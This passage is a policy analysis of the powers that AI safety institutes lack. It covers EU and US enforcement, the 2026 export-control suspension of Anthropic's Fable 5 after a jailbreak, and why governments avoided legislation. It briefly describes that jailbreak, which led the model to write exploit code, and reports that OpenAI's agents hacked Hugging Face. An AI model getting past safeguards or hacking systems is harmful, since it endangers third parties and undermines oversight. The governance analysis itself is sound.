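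After that, the Commission can require the developer to meet its duties under the Act or, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it from the European market. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. A developer may avoid a request by offering commitments during a dialogue, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

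The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, tens of thousands of times the Korean maximum. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a required measure. It must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

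These powers are limited before a model's release, the stage that matters most to safety institutes. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold, so the office may hear of a model while it is still in training. But the office probably could not insist on testing the model before release. The Commission can pull a dangerous model from the European market, but a developer does not need approval to launch one.

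### What changed in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them by requesting information, evaluating models, requiring measures and imposing fines started on 2 August 2026. During the year in between, a developer that broke the rules was acting unlawfully, but the Commission could not yet fine it. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

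In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by up to sixteen months, but it kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

Even a determined regulator would probably take years to get from a first question to a fine, and a model can be obsolete by then. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The new powers have a more immediate effect on early conversations between the office and companies, because a company that receives an informal question knows that a binding one can follow.

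Article 12 gives the Korean institute an official list of tasks and a legal footing that makes it more awkward, though not unlawful, for a minister to close it. Without the article, ETRI could still run the institute much as it did throughout 2025, when the Act was not yet in force. If the EU repealed its rules on general-purpose models, the AI Office could keep its staff under the 2024 decision, but developers could leave its questions unanswered.

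## The binding powers the institutes lack and who holds them

To turn a safety institute into a regulator, a legislature would have to give it separate powers to demand access to models, demand documents, decide how long and how thoroughly to test, require incident reports, publish findings without the developer's consent, delay or stop a release, and penalise companies that disobey. Publishing is a special case, but none of the seven institutes can do any of the rest over a developer's objection. In November 2026 a Commons committee listed ten gaps in UK AISI's position alone. But another authority may hold a power that the institute lacks. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used one such power, which took two of the world's most capable models offline.

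### What the institutes do without each power

Institutes get access to models by agreement, and the developer decides which versions to share. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave the two institutes several early versions of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release, so voluntary access can lead to useful tests when a developer wants help. If a developer refuses, the European Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market, including in France.

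Testers also need documents, because a model's answers cannot show them how its developer trained it or what the developer's own tests found. Institutes read what companies publish and ask for the rest. South Korea's science minister and the European Commission can compel a company to answer. Japan's government cannot punish a refusal, and the federal reporting duty in the United States ended when Biden's order was revoked. Data-protection authorities can often demand documents from AI companies too, but they check how a company handles personal data, not whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

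A developer can grant access but allow so little time that the test is nearly worthless. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of the model Fable 5 before its release. Trump's June order sets a maximum of 30 days, and a developer may offer less or none. The Commission, by contrast, can decide how to conduct its own evaluations.

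Developers usually learn of incidents first, because the models run on their own computers or those of their cloud suppliers. In its October guidance, CAISI asks developers to notify the government, but they are free to ignore the request. The EU and South Korea impose reporting duties instead.

A public body doesn't normally need power over a company to publish its own conclusions. But an institute may have promised confidentiality in return for access, or may fear that a developer it embarrasses won't share its next model. Its own government can also silence it, as officials reportedly did to CAISI days after Trump signed the June order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A statutory duty to publish would protect an institute from pressure by developers and by its own government, but none of the seven appears to have one.

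An institute that finds a dangerous capability can warn the developer and tell ministers, but it cannot delay the release. The Commission can withdraw a model only after its release, and South Korea's minister can intervene only if a company breaks the Act. American officials have used export law to intervene, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined this approach soon after they first used it.

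A company can treat an order as optional if there is no penalty for ignoring it. The Commission can impose heavy fines, while South Korea can impose only small ones. American export law allows criminal as well as civil penalties, and Business Standard reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened Anthropic with both.

The table shows who, outside the institutes, holds each power over frontier models because of the dangers those models pose. Where the entry is "Unknown", someone may still hold the power, since a government may be able to use a law written for another purpose, as the Department of Commerce did.

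| Power | UK | Canada | United States | Japan | Singapore | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand access to a model | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary under the June order; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission | Science minister can inspect premises; access to the model unclear |
| Demand documents | Unknown | Unknown | California, for risk summaries | Government, without penalties | Unknown | European Commission | Science minister |
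| Fix the length and depth of testing | Unknown | Unknown | Voluntary, up to 30 days; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission, for its own evaluations | Unknown |
| Require incident reports | Unknown | Unknown | California; New York from 2027 | Proposed | Unknown | European Commission | Science ministry, for results of monitoring |
| Publish without consent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
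| Delay or stop a release | Unknown | Unknown | Department of Commerce, on disputed authority | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission, after release | Science minister, for breaches of the Act |
| Impose penalties | Unknown | Unknown | Export-control authorities; states | Proposed | Unknown | European Commission | Science minister |
| *Source* | None | None | Rozenshtein; Business Standard; Executive Order 14409; state statutes | AI Promotion Act; outline of the 2026 amendment | None | EU AI Act | AI Framework Act |

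### American state laws

American states have filled part of the gap by placing duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as South Korea's law, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation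 by a large developer.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it. The act applies from 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits.

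The states did not need a national institute for any of this and gave CAISI no role, though California left room for one. Its emergency office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, even one that appears only in guidance, and a developer that opts for the federal standard must then comply with it. CAISI's voluntary guidance on incidents could in principle become binding this way, if California judged it strict enough. Congress could also override the states. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would displace state laws on AI development and require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety.

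### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

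Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to obtain a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

A foreign person here is, roughly, anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts, even if she works for Anthropic. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick's order did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company could not keep serving them that evening and still comply.

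The order also applied to foreign governments. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the order shut out UK AISI, one of the bodies that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release.

### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, gave its version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The administration had then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness".

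A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call was only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Because the calls were private, it is hard to tell which account is right. The two would be partly compatible if Anthropic had asked for evidence before withdrawing the model and officials had taken this as a refusal.

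Anthropic described the jailbreak as asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model it had released months earlier. If so, the demonstration was a poor reason to single out Fable 5.

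But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and they don't rule out that the same trick would get something worse out of the model on a harder target. As the Center for AI Safety noted, Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. Officials therefore had some reason to worry about any flaw in those safeguards, even if taking the model away from hundreds of millions of people was a drastic response to this one.

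There may have been another motive. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

### The legal grounds and what was new about them

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Department of Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other, a regulation, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

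Officials do this through an "is-informed" letter, which is private and takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly regular in the chip trade, where the department has used them to restrict sales to particular Chinese buyers. Lawyers were therefore more surprised by what Lutnick had applied the method to than by the method itself.

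They mainly doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user in Paris who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the model stays on computers Anthropic controls. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

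The department could reply that a user can sometimes extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with spreadsheets and homework.

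His authority looks strongest over the model's weights, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. Giving the weights to a foreign employee is probably a release of technology. That would cover some of Anthropic's staff and almost none of its customers.

The letter's reach was also new, because Lutnick applied a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries to every foreign person in the world. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology, because it worried about the effect on business.

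Four House members, two from each party, objected on procedural grounds in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology, and who had done the technical evaluations.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review's essay was more sceptical. The doubts about remote access seem serious enough that the department could well have lost, but it withdrew the controls a week after the suit began.

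### How the models came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter, on 26 June. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

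The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It promised the government expanded pre-release access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with technical staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).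 He used the word "approve" even though Trump's order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory preclearance.

### CAISI's part

CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers had examined both the original and the improved versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was under instructions not to publish its own account.

It is less clear whether the centre's work led to the letter. In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls at the Department of Commerce. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said responsibility for assessment lay elsewhere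 in the department, and named CAISI.

Kessler's answer implies that CAISI assessed the models before Lutnick wrote, but he described who does such work in general and did not say what the centre had found. If CAISI already thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong on 12 June, Lutnick either had other evidence or gave the jailbreak more weight than the centre's tests. Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved, which fits the second explanation slightly better. Lutnick made the decision under laws that his export bureau administers and that give CAISI no role.

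Within the Department of Commerce, the export bureau could restrict a frontier model, but CAISI, which tests the models, had no say over their release. The bureau relied on others to assess a model, and Kessler said that the bureau's letter had not gone through the review by other departments that a licence application usually gets.

Export law is also a crude substitute for a regulator's powers. It did not entitle officials to a copy of the model, Anthropic's internal test results or a fixed period for testing. Officials obtained promises of earlier access by bargaining while the company's newest product was offline. A company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept offering Americans a model that officials considered dangerous.

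The letter made the scheme look less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't join the scheme. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

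Other governments could not easily copy the American method, because export licensing only controls what leaves a country, and most frontier models are American. If British officials thought an American model too dangerous to release, their export controls would do little to stop the company from offering it in Britain.

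## Why governments chose executive authority

Of the governments that set up institutes without asking their legislatures for powers over frontier models, Britain's explained its choice most fully. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak gave two reasons. His government had a presumption in favour of innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

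Emran Mian, a senior official at DSIT, gave a third reason the week after the summit. MPs had recommended a narrow AI bill and asked why the government had not announced one. Mian replied that the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers to deal with AI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, hearing transcript, 2023). But his examples were the data-protection and competition authorities, neither of which tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Mian treated frontier safety as a separate gap, which the government was filling by hiring experts.

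At the same hearing, an MP asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, about the access to models that companies had promised. Clifford said the agreement was "not a law" and that in theory the companies could walk away from it the next day. The government knew from the start that the institute would depend on the companies' goodwill.

Ministers and analysts have since added other arguments, about speed, trust, flexibility and politics. Some of these arguments explain why a government founded an institute by announcement in 2023, but not why the institute still had no statutory basis in 2026.

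### Speed

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Neither governments nor the developers could predict what those models would be able to do. To test them, the state needed a team within months. The dates suggest that a bill would have taken too long, though Clifford and Mian did not say so outright.

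The table compares two institutes with four attempts to legislate. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a science funder that Parliament created by statute, is probably the fairest comparison for UK AISI because both were new British research bodies with no power over companies.

| Project | Start | First result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, later UK AISI | Announcement, April 2023 | Early findings presented at Bletchley, November 2023 | Just over 6 months |
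| Japan's institute | Prime Minister's announcement, December 2023 | Opening, February 2024 | Almost 2 months |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Announcement, February 2021 | Legal creation, January 2023 | Almost 2 years |
| UK Online Safety Act | White paper, April 2019 | First duties on illegal content, March 2025 | Almost 6 years |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | First duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | Over 4 years |
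| Canada's AI and Data Act | Bill, June 2022 | None; the bill lapsed in January 2025 | Never in force |

The British findings were rough. Mian said that much of the work had not been peer reviewed and that the institute was still building its team. But the researchers did have results to show, including a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

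Speed is a good reason to found an institute by announcement, but it does not explain why there was still no law three years later. If ministers had started on a bill in November 2023 and moved only as fast as they did with the research agency, the law would have been in effect by the end of 2025. Parliaments can also move much faster than the table suggests. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, and South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law a month after a committee merged nineteen bills into one. Bills take years mainly when people disagree about them or governments have other priorities.

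A government could reasonably start with an informal body and legislate once it was running, as South Korea did. But once an institute exists, a law can seem less urgent. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, asked MPs what the rationale would be for switching to another mechanism when the existing one worked.

### Uncertainty

Sunak's second reason was that governments had to understand the technology before they could regulate it. The early AI bills give this argument some support. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Canada's government introduced its bill five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a year later it was proposing amendments to cover systems of that kind. A British law from the same period might well have regulated the wrong thing.

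On the day of the speech, Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, called Sunak's view of what people knew about AI "overly bleak". He pointed to years of research on how the technology works and on its social and ethical risks (University of Oxford, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). His objection is stronger for bias or privacy than for the frontier models that worried Sunak most, because their developers could not predict what the models would be able to do.

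A narrower but stronger objection is that a legislature can require developers to give a government tester access to their models without knowing what level of danger is too high. It would need to know that to ban models above that level. The uncertainty is a reason to require access, because testing is how the government would learn where the limits should be. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's Commons report on ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, lists the missing risk thresholds and the missing power to demand access as separate gaps. Parliament could create the power before anyone sets the thresholds.

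A defender of Sunak could reply that even a duty of access needs technical detail, and Clifford's evidence shows how much. The government wanted to test each model in the form the public would get. For a chatbot, that meant using a chat window. If a developer planned to let customers train the model further on their own data, the testers needed to do that too, and if it planned to publish the whole model, they needed all of it. The British testers also had to make sure the developer kept no record of their questions, some of which drew on secret knowledge. Clifford described the resulting agreements as "hugely complex".

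This was a fair reason to begin with contracts in 2023, but it is weaker now that the institute has had three years of practice in writing them. Parliament could put the duty in an Act and let ministers set the details in regulations, which are much easier to change. California's legislators managed to define which developers their law covers, even if the threshold they chose will become outdated.

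The uncertainty also has no obvious end. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham quoted a letter in which UK AISI said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. The institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If ministers must understand the technology before they legislate, and the technology keeps changing, they may never be able to legislate.

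### Trust

A developer has less reason to tell an institute about a dangerous flaw in its model if the institute can fine the company or stop the release. This argument for executive authority does not weaken with time, unlike the arguments based on speed and uncertainty.

Narayan made a related argument to MPs on 8 July 2026, recorded in the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States got to see models before release through a statute, and that Britain was the only country besides the United States with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited "state capacity", meaning the skill the government had built up, and said that anyone who wanted to change the mechanism should have to show that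 the new one would work as well.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that Britain was relying on the "good graces" of the Americans. He said UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards of one OpenAI model and had only a shortened period to test Anthropic's latest. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, but accepted that Britain could not stop a release and called its access "tenuous".

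Narayan's facts show that a body without legal powers can get access, but not that legal powers would have reduced it, because no government had yet tried them. The European Commission's powers to demand access for an evaluation began on 2 August, less than a month after he spoke, and they mainly concern models already on the market. The institutes of Canada and Japan cannot punish developers either, yet by Narayan's account they do not have the same access, so being unable to punish developers is not enough to win their cooperation. UK AISI also has many good researchers whose findings are useful to developers, and it would not lose them by gaining a statute.

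If companies had a legal duty to cooperate, they might keep their models out of Britain or do only the legal minimum. A company that now volunteers its own worrying results might start sending every answer through its lawyers. This is a real risk, but it depends on exactly what the law lets the institute do.

### What accident investigators can and cannot do

A public body can have the power to demand evidence without the power to punish, although the argument from trust depends on the two going together. Aviation has long kept them separate. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States. Congress gave it the power to issue subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents and testimony) and to inspect wreckage and records. But it cannot write safety rules, fine an airline or ground a plane. Those powers belong to other bodies,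 mainly the Federal Aviation Administration. British air accident investigators have similar powers to the board's.

The board nevertheless relies heavily on cooperation. It invites the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and others to join an investigation as "parties" and provide engineers, because they know the aircraft best. It does not accept lawyers or insurers as party representatives. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a manufacturer's engineers can help find the cause of a crash without the report being used against their employer in such a suit. The FAA takes part in investigations and can act on what it learns, so the protection is incomplete, but companies still participate.

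Aviation provides some data on how reporting changes when people stop fearing punishment. In 1975 the FAA started a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the following year NASA, which had no such power, took over handling the reports. The scheme has since collected well over a million reports. Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents but protected them from punishment and kept their names confidential. Reports rose from about 15 in a year to more than 900 in the first year under the new system.

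These cases support the claim that people tell more to a body that will not punish them. They also suggest that reporting need not be voluntary, because the Danish system was compulsory. But the cases involve individual pilots and controllers, and an AI company, which has lawyers, investors and competitors, may respond to incentives differently. No one seems to have compared what developers tell UK AISI with what they tell a regulator such as the EU AI Office, and the office's enforcement powers are too recent for a good test.

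The analogy with crash investigations has a weakness that favours voluntary cooperation. Crash investigators know that something went wrong and have wreckage to examine. A safety institute wants to find dangers before an accident, and often only the developer knows what information exists. A subpoena is less useful when the institute does not know which documents to request, so candour probably matters more in AI testing than in a crash investigation.

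Two recent proposals try to add legal powers while preserving companies' candour. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the new British enforcement powers to go to a separate regulator and not to UK AISI, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. An Australian parliamentary committee wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must hand over about potential unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The Australian proposal is close to the Danish arrangement.

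Officials and companies can also trust each other too much. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about Clifford, whom Anthropic had appointed to a global lobbying role while he still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this a clear conflict of interest. She did not suggest that it had affected the 2023 access agreements, but an institute that depends on companies' goodwill is poorly placed to dispel such worries.

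### Flexibility

An executive body can hire people and change its work without waiting for a new law. Mian told MPs in 2023 that his department had worried about attracting experts to government and had been pleasantly surprised by the researchers who came from universities and AI companies. The institute added a team on criminal misuse in 2025 because a minister decided that it should. Burnham used this freedom similarly in November 2026. He asked UK AISI to publish its letter about the growing risks that same afternoon and offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

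The Trump administration used the same freedom to rename CAISI and to stop it from publishing its assessments. In Britain, the institute demonstrated a model's class bias at the Bletchley summit in 2023, but in February 2025 the minister responsible for it told Parliament that its work was not focused on deciding what counts as bias. These governments may have had good reasons for the changes, but none of them needed a legislature's approval to make them.

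A government can change an institute's funding just as easily, subject to the legislature's annual vote on spending. The British institute has far more funding than the American one, although both rest on executive authority.

The need for flexibility is a good argument against a detailed statute, but a poor argument against a short one. A badly written statute could freeze an institute's work in a field that changes every few months. But legislators can require that an institute exist and publish its results, and leave the research programme to the researchers. The Act that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency leaves the agency free to choose its projects, exempts it from the usual rules on public procurement, and protects it from closure for ten years. South Korea's law lets the government add to its institute's tasks by decree.

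### The bill that Labour promised

Sunak's Conservative government could say that it was waiting for evidence, but the Labour Party did not think it needed to wait. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the parliamentary session, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. However, the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

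A bill still looked likely in November 2024, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. He also planned to turn UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. These changes would have altered the institute's legal basis and its access to models, and answered most of the objections to the 2023 arrangement.

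In February 2025 British newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration. By that summer Kyle was talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which pushed the date back further. Starmer left office in July 2026 without introducing a bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* (2026) reported that members of the House of Lords were frustrated by the delay and that there had been no progress under Burnham either.

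This history is the best evidence of which arguments mattered. Labour had already decided in 2024 that it could write a law for the most powerful models despite the uncertainty, and it had a large majority to pass it with. Between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, the political circumstances changed much more than the science of evaluation, where no development made an access duty harder to write.

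The dispute over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work also delayed the AI bill. It had dominated the last stages of a separate bill on data, which the two Houses sent back and forth. After that, ministers had reason to fear that any AI bill would turn into another fight about copyright. Kyle's wish to settle AI and copyright together may have been sensible policy, but it meant that a fairly simple duty on a few companies had to wait for agreement on one of the hardest questions in the field.

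### How Canada's bill died

Canada's government tried to legislate before it had an institute. In June 2022 François-Philippe Champagne introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and told a company to stop using or offering a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for the most serious offences could have reached C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

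The bill also had problems unrelated to the United States. It left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether it covered them. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing it, and that the industry minister would be regulating an industry he was supposed to promote. Champagne proposed extensive amendments in 2023. A Commons committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in 2024, but it started with the privacy provisions and never reached those on AI.

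On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as Prime Minister, and the Governor General ended the parliamentary session on his advice. Unpassed government bills lapse when a session ends, so C-27 lapsed after two and a half years in Parliament.

The bill died two weeks before Donald Trump took office, so his opposition to AI regulation cannot have killed it, though it may have contributed to the failure to revive it. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI in the next government, said in June 2025 that Canada had overemphasized warnings and regulation, and that he would not bring the bill back in the same form. The Canadian institute carried on because it had never depended on the bill, but it lost its best chance of working alongside someone with binding powers.

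### Growth and Washington

The British government has been open about growth's influence on its approach to AI. In his speech, Sunak called the presumption in favour of innovation a "point of principle", and Labour ministers kept much of his approach. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, argued in New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) that Starmer's government had adopted Silicon Valley's habit of treating regulation as the opposite of innovation. She thought an Act could help innovation by settling who is liable when AI fails. Ministers were willing to pass laws changing regulation when the aim was growth. At the hearing in July 2026, Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs about a bill that would let regulators relax rules for companies trying out new products, and he expected many of its uses to involve AI.

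Ministers may also have held back to please Washington. This is mostly an inference, but a fair amount of evidence supports it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans against excessive regulation. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Kyle renamed the British institute three days later. The British government said it didn't sign because the text did not sufficiently address global governance and national security. More than 100 British parliamentarians later backed a campaign urging Starmer to resist American pressure against strict rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Their support shows that they believed this pressure existed, but not how much it influenced him. His government responded publicly that existing regulators already covered AI.

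Narayan described Britain's position to the Business and Trade Committee. The United States has about 75% of the world's data centre capacity, and Britain has hardly any. British ministers wanted American chips, and their "AI growth zones" programme had drawn more than £28 billion of private investment, some of it from American companies. He said that the absence of leading AI companies in Britain limited what the government could do. This is a little too simple, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. A government in this position could lose chips and investment by annoying American companies or the president who speaks up for them.

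The same dependence can be a reason to legislate. A voluntary arrangement with American companies lasts only as long as both they and the American government are willing to continue it, as the shutdown of Fable 5 had shown a few weeks before the hearing. A British law would still leave Britain dependent on the American government's goodwill, and it would be difficult to enforce against foreign companies. But it would give the companies a legal reason to keep sharing their models with Britain if the American government or their shareholders preferred that they did not.

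### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

In 2026 British ministers repeatedly said that they might legislate, without saying when. Narayan told MPs in July that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for access to models. Later that summer, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had behaved dangerously in tests, he told Reuters that ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*.

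Parliament pressed Narayan to be more definite. Onwurah asked in her September letter whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and pointed out that regulators could not test systems before release (LBC, *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*). Narayan (2026) told the chair of the business committee in a letter of 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

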